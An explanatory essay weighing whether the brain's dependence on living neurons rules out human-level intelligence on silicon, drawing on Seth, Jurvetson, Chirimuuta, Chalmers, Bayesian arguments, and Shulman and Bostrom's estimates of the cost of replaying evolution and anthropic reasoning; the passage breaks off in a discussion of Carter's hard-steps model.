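# Does the dependence of human intelligence on the brain rule out human-level intelligence on other substrates?

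## What does it mean for human intelligence to depend on its substrate?

Human intelligence runs on living cells, and no other intelligence of its level is known to have evolved. The question is whether another substrate could support intelligence of the same level. A system's substrate, which some authors call its medium, is the physical material and components that carry out its processing, such as neurons in a brain or silicon transistors in a computer. A capacity depends on its substrate if it is impossible or infeasible without a particular kind of material. Digestion depends on its substrate because a stomach has to act chemically on actual food. Both a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can do long division, so long division doesn't depend on its substrate. People disagree about whether human intelligence is more like digestion or long division. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president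 at Google, argues in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that intelligence is independent of its substrate, a view he discussed in an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT. Others think that living tissue does work that no other material could do.

Brain tissue consists largely of neurons and the cells that support them. A neuron collects signals from other neurons through its branching inputs, and when the combined voltage passes a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. When the spike reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it usually releases molecules that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, which is a large part of how brains learn. The cortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, a few millimetres thick and, in humans, deeply folded.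 It is central to perception, planning and language, and much of it repeats a similar arrangement of layers and cell types.

### An essay and a reply

*The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a January 2026 essay in *Noema* magazine by the University of Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth, argues that consciousness probably belongs to living things and that ordinary digital computers are unlikely to have it. Computer designers separate software from hardware so that a program gives the same result on any machine able to run it. Brains were not designed this way, and Seth finds "no sharp separation between 'mindware' and 'wetware'" in them, because the signalling among neurons mingles with the chemistry that keeps each cell alive. He infers that nobody can take for granted that a silicon part could replace a neuron, and that being conscious may require being alive. He admits that he has no knock-down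 argument for the second point and that his remains a minority view.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson replied on his blog on 25 January, in a post titled *Is intelligence substrate-dependent?* The post concedes most of the argument it is rebutting and adds evidence for it. Jurvetson writes that a neuron takes in far more connections than a chip's wiring layers could bring to a single gate, and that those connections keep changing, so a detailed copy of a brain in mainstream silicon "may be impossible, for now and the foreseeable future". But he argues that even if human intelligence depends fully on its substrate, it does not follow that human-level intelligence is impossible on a different one. Biological evolution has given us one existence proof, an actual case showing that such intelligence is possible, which does not exclude others. He adds that the material of our brains is not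 very different from that of less intelligent animals, and that humans pulled ahead by adding more cortex of the same repeating kind, "not a better substrate but more of it".

The remark about existence proofs is a point of logic. It shows that "every possible case runs on neurons" doesn't follow from "every known case runs on neurons", but it gives no positive reason to expect a case that doesn't. The remarks about animal tissue and extra cortex are claims about biology, which biologists can check. If a mouse has much the same tissue as a human and cannot do algebra, then the tissue is not sufficient for human-level intelligence, though it could still be necessary. Someone who thinks living neurons are indispensable can agree that humans simply have more of them. The biology does weaken one version of substrate dependence, which holds that human cells contain some special ingredient that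 explains human minds.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Jurvetson summarises his opponent's view as being that "conscious human intelligence" is tightly coupled to living tissue, but Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence. His essay treats intelligence as mainly about doing things, such as finishing a crossword, assembling furniture or getting through a tricky family situation. In a longer research article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he adopts the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Even a desert ant that learns its way home arguably has some intelligence by that standard.

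Seth follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in defining a creature as conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there probably is for a bat but probably not for a stone. Consciousness and intelligence may support each other. Regret, unlike disappointment, seems to require the ability to compare courses of action. But Seth thinks it plausible that neither logic nor the laws of nature require one to accompany the other, and his essay describes present AI systems as "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways".

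The essay never denies Jurvetson's conclusion that human-level intelligence could exist on another substrate. His reply works better against the claim that intelligence itself needs neurons, which neither man quite holds.

The distinction also affects what a computer simulation of a brain could achieve. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and if consciousness is like rain in this respect, a very accurate simulation of a brain might still lack it. Intelligence seems different, because a program that simulates a strong chess player and prints out strong moves has produced strong moves, whatever went on inside it. Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is broadly about doing.

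### Substrate, architecture and scale

"More cortex, same tissue" assumes that a brain's material can be distinguished from its wiring and its size. Suppose an experimenter could alter a patch of mouse cortex at will. Reconnecting the same neurons in a new pattern would change its architecture, the way its components fit together. Adding ten times as many neurons of the same types, in the same repeating pattern, would change its scale, the number of components of a given kind. Replacing the neurons with cells that have a different chemistry, or with transistors, while keeping the wiring diagram, would change its substrate. According to Jurvetson, human intelligence evolved mainly through a change of scale.

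In real brains, size, material and architecture are not independent. A bigger cortex needs longer fibres, which alters the layout. Connections strengthen and weaken through chemical processes in and around the cells, so a brain's material partly determines how its architecture changes over time.

Jurvetson nevertheless expects that engineers can find a dividing line. He suggests that some of the tissue only does upkeep, much as a computer's power supply keeps the machine running without affecting how it computes. The hard part is finding the right level of detail to copy. A case that Seth recounts in a footnote weakens the power-supply comparison. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection by keeping and varying the more successful designs, to configure chips whose internal connections can change. Some of the resulting circuits exploited the position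 of their components relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to get round this by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. The circuits mixed computing parts with supporting parts because nothing in the procedure penalised designs that did so.

Seth concludes that evolved systems can depend on their material in ways no engineer would choose, and brains have had far longer than Thompson's chips to develop such dependence. In Thompson's chips, though, the dependence was a property of particular circuits, each of which did its task in a peculiar way. The task itself need not have depended on the power supply, and a conventionally designed chip could presumably do it. Similarly, showing that the human brain relies on many quirks of living cells would leave open whether something without those quirks could do what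 people do with their brains.

### Functionalism and multiple realization

The best-known argument that the material is secondary comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who proposed a theory of mind called functionalism in the 1960s. A rival theory held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, and that pain, for instance, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. Putnam objected that mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different brains, and he found it implausible that they could share a state such as pain only if its physical basis were exactly the same in each of them. He proposed that pain is any state that plays the right causal role, whatever it physically consists of. Injury causes it, and it produces distress and avoidance and interacts with the creature's other states in characteristic ways.

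If he was right, minds allow multiple realization, which means that systems can produce the same capacity by relevantly different physical means. A spring trap and a glue trap differ relevantly because they catch mice by different mechanisms. A difference in colour between two spring traps is also physical, but it doesn't affect how they catch mice.

Functionalism alone does not imply that silicon can support a mind. Something defined by its function may work in many materials without working in all of them; Seth gives the example that a computer cannot be made of cheese. The conclusion about silicon requires a further thesis, computational functionalism, which holds that the organisation that matters for a mind is computational, so any material able to carry out the right computations would suffice. Seth argues against this thesis but leaves room for a broader functionalism, in which the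 relevant organisation might include chemical diffusion or the continuous timing of events. Putnam turned against functionalism. By 1988 he was arguing that one mental state could correspond to many different computational states, just as he had earlier argued that it could correspond to many physical ones.

Defenders of machine intelligence can rely on a weaker claim than Putnam's original theory. His theory required that a creature with a different internal makeup could be in the same mental state as a person. A machine can match what people can do through any process that completes the same tasks.

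### Three strengths of "cannot"

The claim that intelligence cannot exist without neurons may mean that such intelligence is logically impossible. The idea of a non-living intelligence would then contradict itself, like the idea of a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics were. This is hard to maintain if intelligence is defined as achieving goals in many environments, since that definition does not mention life.

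A weaker claim is that the laws of nature forbid it, which philosophers call nomological impossibility. For example, a spaceship that travels faster than light is a coherent idea, but the laws of physics rule it out. Seth's doubts about silicon neurons are of this kind. He sees no contradiction in imagining a perfect silicon replacement, but he thinks the chemistry of real cells gives good reason to believe nobody could make one, and he has little patience with arguments that start by asking us to imagine one anyway.

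An even weaker claim is that reproducing human intelligence on another substrate would always take more resources than people have. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, illustrates this kind of limit in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) with the Babbage machine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer made of metal gears. The mathematics of computation allows such a machine to run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. In her terms, a system has "practical medium dependence" if its full functionality cannot feasibly be reproduced in a fundamentally different material. She argues that the brain is such a system because of the energy and materials that reproducing it would require. She counts something as feasible if it falls within a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, setting aside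 speculation about unrealistic new technologies.

The line between what is physically impossible and what is merely impractical is not sharp. Chirimuuta considers a calculation as good as physically impossible if it needs a planet-sized computer and the whole output of the sun for a billion years, but not if it merely exceeds present electricity supplies. She grants that judgments of infeasibility can be unstable, because a breakthrough in power generation or computing machinery might overturn them. The two kinds of claim also require different evidence to refute, since a coherent thought experiment is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible in principle but has no bearing on an estimate of the resources required.

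A slogan such as "minds need carbon" can express claims of very different strength. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish the claim that consciousness depends on some intrinsic nature of carbon from the more modest claim that carbon is a better building material. Carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon, and its oxidation products are gases, whereas silicon oxidizes to sand. The paper also grades fourteen challenges to digital consciousness by their force. Its scale differs from the one above and concerns consciousness, but its lowest grade has a useful parallel for intelligence. That grade covers objections that count against computational functionalism but leave conscious digital machines possible. Similarly, an objection could refute the standard theory of why a machine might think without showing that no machine can.

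### Human-level and human-like

It matters just as much whether human-level or human-like intelligence is supposed to depend on neurons. Human-level intelligence is performance that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, however a system achieves it. Human-like intelligence works as the human mind does and, for some authors, includes understanding and consciousness. Bubble sort and merge sort, an example that Campero and colleagues use, produce the same sorted list from the same input but follow different steps. Similarly, a machine could match human performance without working as the human mind does.

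Some apparent disagreements shrink once the two are distinguished. Chirimuuta concludes that "human-like AGI" is not feasible on digital hardware. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas.) Her demanding definition of human-like AGI includes consciousness and understanding, and requires the machine to work by approximating the brain's algorithms. She does not rule out that artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI that are built from simplified mathematical versions of neurons, have or will have "an alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call intelligence.

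Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, already have human-level intelligence. According to Daily Nous' summary, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, and call the new machines "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined". Whether they are right is a matter of evidence, but their thesis and Chirimuuta's could both be true.

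Human-level intelligence would therefore remain possible on silicon even if human-like intelligence depended completely on living neurons. To rule it out, someone would have to show that certain tasks, and not only the human way of doing them, require living tissue. Seth suggests that biological systems may have patterns of organisation that are necessary for particular forms of intelligence, and that it might never be possible to simulate some of them adequately in silicon. He mentions the biologist Michael Levin, who argues that the active nature of living material gives it access to distinctive kinds of competence. Seth presents this as a provocative possibility. It would count against Jurvetson only if the missing competence let people do something that a machine built on other principles could not.

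## Does one evolved example show that no other route exists?

Written out in full, the argument from the human case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence depends on neurons.
2. Human intelligence is the only known case of human-level intelligence.
3. Therefore, human-level intelligence requires neurons.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, which was Jurvetson's point about existence proofs. A pendulum clock needs gravity to keep time, but a quartz watch counts the vibrations of a crystal and works in orbit. Someone who had seen only pendulum clocks might wrongly conclude that all timekeeping requires gravity.

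Shulman and Bostrom (2012) argue in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that human evolution shows variation and selection can produce intelligence, but not that they are the only way or the easiest one for engineers. Similarly, the brain shows that biological tissue can support intelligence, but not that it is the only or easiest material to use.

The argument would be valid if every possible case of a capacity had to depend on whatever its only known case depends on. But this rule does not hold in general. Insects were the only flying animals for a very long time, and an observer who followed the rule then would have wrongly concluded that flight requires six legs. The rule would also imply that human-level intelligence requires oxygen, glucose, a body temperature close to 37 °C and being a primate. Anyone who treats neurons as essential but not these other features needs a further reason.

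A narrower, more defensible premise is that only neurons can do what neurons do in producing human-level intelligence. This may be true, but it nearly restates the conclusion, and having only one example does not support it. Supporting it would require evidence from neuroscience and engineering that identifies what neurons do that nothing else can. Even specifying what that might be is difficult. Campero and colleagues note that a single objection to digital minds can be a claim about the brain's chemistry, about its use of continuous quantities, or about a computation too complex for any digital machine to finish in reasonable time.

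Comparing independent solutions to a problem is the usual way to separate what the problem requires from what one solution happens to use. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) applies this test in a working hypothesis about what any adaptive system must compute. If a function appears in lineages that could not have inherited it from a common ancestor, Page takes it to be a requirement of adaptation and not a product of one substrate. His six functions include judging things as good or bad for the organism and distinguishing oneself from one's surroundings, and he finds versions of them in amoebae, which have no neurons. But amoebae, fish, insects and mammals all consist of living cells, so his comparison can't show whether cells are necessary, and for human-level intelligence there is no second case to compare.

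If "human-level" means "human-like", right down to the cells, then human-level intelligence requires neurons by definition. A machine could run a hospital and prove new theorems without being a counterexample. Defining flight as what birds do with feathers would likewise make it true that only birds fly. Seth classes this habit as a form of anthropocentrism, in which people treat the human case as a definition rather than as one example of how various properties might come together. People who use "human-like" to mean "conscious" or "able to understand" need a separate argument that consciousness or understanding requires neurons, because their definition doesn't mention cells.

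### What the evidence is worth

An invalid argument can still offer some evidence for its conclusion. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, can show how much. Let A be the hypothesis that only living tissue can support human-level intelligence, and B the hypothesis that many materials can. Someone undecided gives each a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. To update, they multiply those odds by the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true.

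The evidence is that the one known case, which evolved, consists of living tissue. If A is true, it had to. If B is true, it still had to, because natural selection works on organisms that reproduce, and on Earth those are all built from cells. Evolution had no opportunity to try transistors. The evidence has a probability of 1 on either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. (That intelligence evolved at all is a separate piece of evidence, complicated by an observation selection effect: nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't.)

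Evolution has used some materials other than soft tissue. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, build shells of silica, and limpets harden their teeth with an iron mineral. One could object that if many materials can support intelligence, perhaps evolution should have found one of the others. I don't think this changes the odds much.

Cells still have to grow every such structure, and each step towards a mineral brain would have had to help its owner survive. Suppose that, if B is true, evolution had a 5% chance of building intelligence out of something other than living tissue, which is a generous estimate. The probability that we would be made of cells would then be 95% under B, and the fact that we are would raise the probability of A from 50% to about 51%.

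Now suppose that engineers make 100 serious attempts to build human-level intelligence out of other materials, and that each has a 1% chance of success if B is true. All 100 fail. The chance of this is 1 under A and 0.99^100, or about 0.37, under B. The odds therefore move from even to about 2.7 to 1 (1/0.37) in favour of A, and its probability rises from 50% to about 73%.

Evolution works only with living tissue, so human intelligence would have arisen there whether or not other materials could also support it. Its dependence on the brain is therefore not evidence that only living tissue can support human-level intelligence. Failed attempts to build it in other materials are evidence for that claim, because they might have succeeded if the claim were false. One clear success would disprove it.

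The size of the shift depends heavily on the 1%, which is made up. Other values give very different results:

| Chance of success per attempt, if B is true | Chance that all 100 fail, if B is true | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.37 | 73% |
| 5% | 0.006 | 99% |

Multiplying 0.99 by itself 100 times also requires the attempts to be independent. Suppose all 100 teams use the same design. If B is true, that design has a 1% chance of being sound, and a sound design works every time. The 100 failures are then no stronger evidence for A than a single failure, and the probability of A rises only to about 50.3%.

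Seth observes that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive, and he gives this as one simple reason to take seriously the idea that consciousness requires life. Given the calculation, this seems to be weak evidence. For most of history, no non-living thing was complicated enough to be a plausible candidate, so the pattern would have looked the same whether or not life was necessary.

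### What counts as a serious attempt

In this calculation, an attempt is serious if it would have had a real chance of succeeding, supposing that other materials can do the job. Effort and expense alone do not make it serious. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture republished by HackerNoon, Wilbur Wright said that engineers already had adequate wings and sufficiently light engines. In the 1890s, an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground at 30 to 40 miles per hour, but then had an accident because its operators could not balance and steer it. Wright considered every other difficulty minor by comparison.

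Many of the crashes that made artificial flight look doubtful in 1901 had a common cause, which was unrelated to the material of the wings. Attempts at machine intelligence could likewise fail because they lack a good architecture or training method, and such failures would be little evidence about whether silicon can support intelligence.

Some attempts also lack the necessary computing power. Shulman and Bostrom report that a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetical operations per second to run, and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. A human brain has just under 100 billion neurons, so a network of that size would need roughly 10^14 operations per second with the simple model and 10^17 with the realistic one. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10^16. It was too slow to run a realistic copy of a whole brain, so a failure to run one on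 it would not have been evidence for A. A program that didn't copy the brain might need far less computing power, but nobody knew how much less, so it is hard to say how many of the older failures in AI should count as evidence.

The standard for success also has to stay fixed. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes sceptics who accepted that computers could play chess but doubted that they could make art. Once computers made attractive pictures, these sceptics asked whether the art had real soul in it. Anyone who changes the test after each success will conclude that machines have failed, whatever the machines do. Today's AI systems are attempts in silicon too, and if Chen, Belkin and colleagues are right that some already have human-level intelligence, A is false.

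### What the brain does prove

Optimists also argue from the human case. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the brain produces intelligence, so intelligence is physically possible, so engineers can probably build a machine that has it. The step to physical possibility is sound, since whatever exists is possible. The step to engineering rests on past cases of things that seemed beyond the reach of mere mechanism and turned out not to be. The leading example in the book's supplement is urea, a component of urine, which Friedrich Wöhler synthesised in 1828 without using a living body. The supplement adds in a note that some historians think this discovery mattered less than textbooks suggest.

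Wöhler's synthesis of urea is a good example against vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain something beyond ordinary chemistry, but it is a poor example for intelligence in silicon. His urea was the same molecule that kidneys excrete, so he showed that a product of life need not come from a living thing, but not that it could be made of something else. By analogy, the fact that the brain is physical gives some reason to think that people could one day build an intelligent system out of artificial cells, but no direct reason to think that they could build one out of transistors.

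The inference from brains to silicon needs further premises. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI consciousness whose authors include Seth, identifies three. A computer must be able in principle to simulate whatever matters in the brain's activity. The simulation must be feasible on hardware people could physically build. And it must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on.

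Mathematics doesn't guarantee the first of these, though people sometimes think it does. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules, can compute anything that a systematic procedure can compute. It doesn't establish whether the brain's operations are of that kind. Showing that they are would require the much stronger and more controversial thesis that a Turing machine could simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes. Chandaria and colleagues, following the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, call the inference from the mathematical thesis directly to a computational mind the "Church-Turing fallacy".

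The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, nevertheless thinks the evidence favours the view that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The known low-level laws of physics appear to be computable, and a brain is a network of parts that obey them. Some critics reply that brains use continuous quantities, which a digital machine can only approximate. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so their proper functioning can't depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. A simulation might not reproduce exactly what a certain person did on a certain occasion, but it would produce something the person might have done with slightly different background noise, which would be enough for intelligence.

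This is a strong reply to the worry about precision, but it does not settle what resources the simulation would need. The requirement to preserve mental organisation is easier to meet for intelligence, which is a matter of what a system does, than for consciousness. If a machine could match human intelligence without simulating a brain, the existence of brains would be only weak evidence that the machine was possible.

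Experiments that move a nervous system's organisation to another substrate are better evidence than the existence of brains. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory and AGI, cites work that mapped the wiring of a nematode worm and a fruit fly onto robots or simulated agents, and reports that their behaviour closely resembled the animals'. The paper calls the human brain the only successful natural implementation of the abilities expected of AGI, but does not treat copying its physical architecture as necessary for AI. The animal results suggest that some behaviour survives a change of material, but they are far from showing that human reasoning would.

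### Flight and digestion

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares artificial intelligence to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated" to be possible before people achieved it. The comparison is encouraging partly because we know that people succeeded. Birds alone were not enough to establish that an aluminium machine could fly. People also had to understand lift, which depends on the shape of a wing and its speed through the air, and on the wing's material only in that it must be light and strong enough.

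Stomachs show that digestion is possible, just as brains show that intelligence is possible, but this gives no reason to think a computer could digest food. Chalmers imagines gradually replacing the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern. Eventually the system stops breaking down food or extracting energy from it. It no longer digests, because those chemical processes are part of digestion.

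Chalmers uses the example to introduce the idea of an "organizational invariant". A system's causal topology is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what they are made of. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Digestion and flying don't qualify. An aeroplane, for example, can keep its causal topology while parked on the ground. Flight is possible with many materials, but it requires a certain physical relation to the air, which a flight simulator lacks.

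Chalmers argues that most mental properties, including learning, perception and belief, depend on the role that states play in a larger system. Another system with the same causal topology would therefore have them too, provided it was suitably connected to its environment. He needs a separate and more contentious argument for consciousness. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it. But Harnad ties cognition to feeling, and he distinguishes the problem of how and why we feel from that of how we can do what we do. His objection therefore has more force against human-like intelligence than against human-level performance.

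*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) distinguishes multiple realizability from medium flexibility. Mouse-catching is multiply realizable because different mechanisms can do it, but every mousetrap has to deal with actual mice. A medium-flexible process is less constrained, because it depends on a pattern that many physical media could carry. The paper argues that neural processing is at least partly medium-flexible, since the functionally relevant features of spikes are ones such as frequency and timing, which signals in another medium could share.

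Some of what brains do, like digestion, requires particular chemicals. For example, brains release hormones that make the body grow, and a description of those hormones can't have the same effect. Solving a crossword clue is more like long division, because the answer is the same in ink or in pixels. Assembling furniture is more like flight, because it requires a body that can push and grip real objects, but the body doesn't have to be made of any particular material. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, most of what it produces is closer to long division or flight than to digestion.

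Even digestion doesn't strictly depend on living tissue. In the eighteenth century, Lazzaro Spallanzani showed that gastric juice could dissolve meat in a glass tube, and hot, strong acid can break proteins into amino acids without enzymes. So if intelligence depended on chemistry, it would not follow that it depended on life.

The flight comparison also gives optimists a reason for caution, because even if many materials could perform a function, a suitable one may not be available yet. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, published in the nineteenth century, concluded that people would not fly until they found a material as strong, rigid, elastic and light for its bulk as a goose quill. Until then flight was "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable", which is close to what Chirimuuta says about reproducing the brain. The article assumed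 that the flyer's own muscles would supply the power, but when the Wright brothers flew in 1903, they used a petrol engine and wings of wood and cloth.

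## What does our own evolution reveal about how hard intelligence is to produce?

The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but such intelligence could still be extremely hard to produce. Several authors have argued from our evolution that it is within engineers' reach. Moravec thought that because natural selection had produced several intelligent animals under tight constraints, people should have "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Chalmers's version has two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

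Both arguments rely on a contrast between evolution and engineering. Evolution proceeds through random variations on existing organisms, and those that reproduce best spread, whereas engineers can plan ahead and test theories. In the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman therefore treats evolution's record as an upper bound on difficulty, since intelligent search should more easily produce anything that blind search can. But if that bound is high, intelligence could still be very hard to engineer, so it matters how hard it was to evolve.

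### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that someone like Chalmers might have in mind. The argument from problem difficulty leaves open how engineers will build the machine:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
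4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced us and that people will probably get round to anything that isn't extremely difficult. Inferring that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did requires some optimism about human ingenuity, and the evidence for that optimism has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of computer science. Too much optimism would make the argument pointless, because if engineers could solve even the problems that defeat evolution, it wouldn't matter whether intelligence was one of them.

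The argument from evolutionary algorithms uses the same two premises and a third, that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection that produced us. Engineers could then run genetic algorithms, the technique Thompson used on his chips, until human-level intelligence appeared, without having to understand intelligence themselves. This would take a great deal of computing power.

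### The cost of replaying evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to reproduce the evolution of intelligence with a genetic algorithm. They started with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because engineers can skip much of what came before. For example, a computer runs on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. The algorithm must test each variant, and testing an artificial animal would plausibly mean simulating its brain as it develops and learns, so they counted neurons rather than organisms.

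About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Allowing ten times as many neurons to include all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons together. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would mean running all these neurons a billion times faster than real time, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons in real time.

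The cost then depends on how much detail each neuron needs. Multiplying 10^34 by the cost per neuron, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), gives these totals:

| Type of model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
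| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousandth of what their own assumptions seem to imply. This makes little difference to their conclusion, because the fastest supercomputer of the time reached only 10^16 FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century of progress at that rate would have reached only about 10^31.

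They expect engineers to need far less than this, because natural selection is a wasteful way to look for intelligence. It favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, and a better brain often doesn't, since it uses energy and can delay maturity. In a dangerous place, an animal may die before its ability to learn becomes useful. Much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. A population can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas a programmer would notice the problem and try something else. Engineers could select directly for reasoning, using a series of gradually harder tests in a simple simulated world.

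A sceptic could reply that general intelligence would evolve only in a realistic environment, and that simulating one down to its microscopic physics would take far too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one most like nature. But they have no good way to estimate how much computation could be saved. The saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the argument that we could create intelligence by repeating evolution on computers might need as many as 30. They doubt that this argument succeeds. The objection doesn't affect the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't require anyone to repeat evolution.

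### One planet in 10^1000

Both arguments assume that if evolution produced human intelligence, producing it wasn't hard. Suppose it wasn't hard, and on most planets with life a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours. Now suppose no such path exists, and evolution needs so much luck that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. In both cases, every civilization that investigates its own origins will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, because planets where it failed have no civilizations to investigate.

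Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. People could have existed on a planet where no animal had sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect not to find any. Bats and dolphins have it, which is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because anyone able to ask the question would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, however hard it was to evolve.

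If intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, the estimate of the computation needed to simulate its evolution would also be much too low. The estimate covers the history of one planet, but anyone relying on the same blind process would have to simulate an enormous number of planets to expect one success.

### God's Coin Toss

How much we can infer from our own existence is disputed in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading approaches with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone in another room. You know the set-up, and you see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

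According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among (here, everyone God creates). Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, you had only a 1% chance (10 in 1,000). Finding yourself in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times more likely given heads, so the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101.

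Under an additional principle, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman's slides describe a radio show that phones one random number if a coin lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. SIA treats existing as something like getting the call. Tails would have created 100 times as many people, so under SIA it is 100 times as likely as heads before you know your room number. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by a factor of 100, which makes the odds even.

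SSA and SIA also disagree about evolution. Under SSA, what matters is the proportion of your reference class that would observe what you do. If that class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether it evolved on most planets with life or only 1 in 10^1000. The observation is equally likely in both cases, so someone who began undecided should remain undecided. Under SIA, the number of observers matters too. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, which multiplies the odds that it evolves easily by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if the biological evidence favoured the view that intelligence is hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't.

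Many people would take this as a reason to distrust SIA, which also has stranger consequences. If there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes it certain. But SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, or filled the galaxy once it had evolved, few observers would be on a planet as old as ours and see no sign of other civilisations.

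People who accept SSA alone need evidence not guaranteed by the selection effect. Some comes from intelligence in animals outside our own line of descent, such as crows and octopuses. The timing of our evolution also provides some, because a civilization could have evolved early or late, even though every civilization will find that it evolved.

### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter published the argument from dates in 1983. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Carter thought it odd that evolution should take about as long as the Earth stays habitable, since the pace of evolution has nothing to do with how fast the Sun brightens. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it typically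 took about that long, the match would be a coincidence. But if it typically takes far longer than a star's lifetime, then most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do will usually produce it late. Carter preferred this explanation, which implies that intelligent life is very rare.

He attributed the slowness to a few essential events called hard steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a step as hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time".

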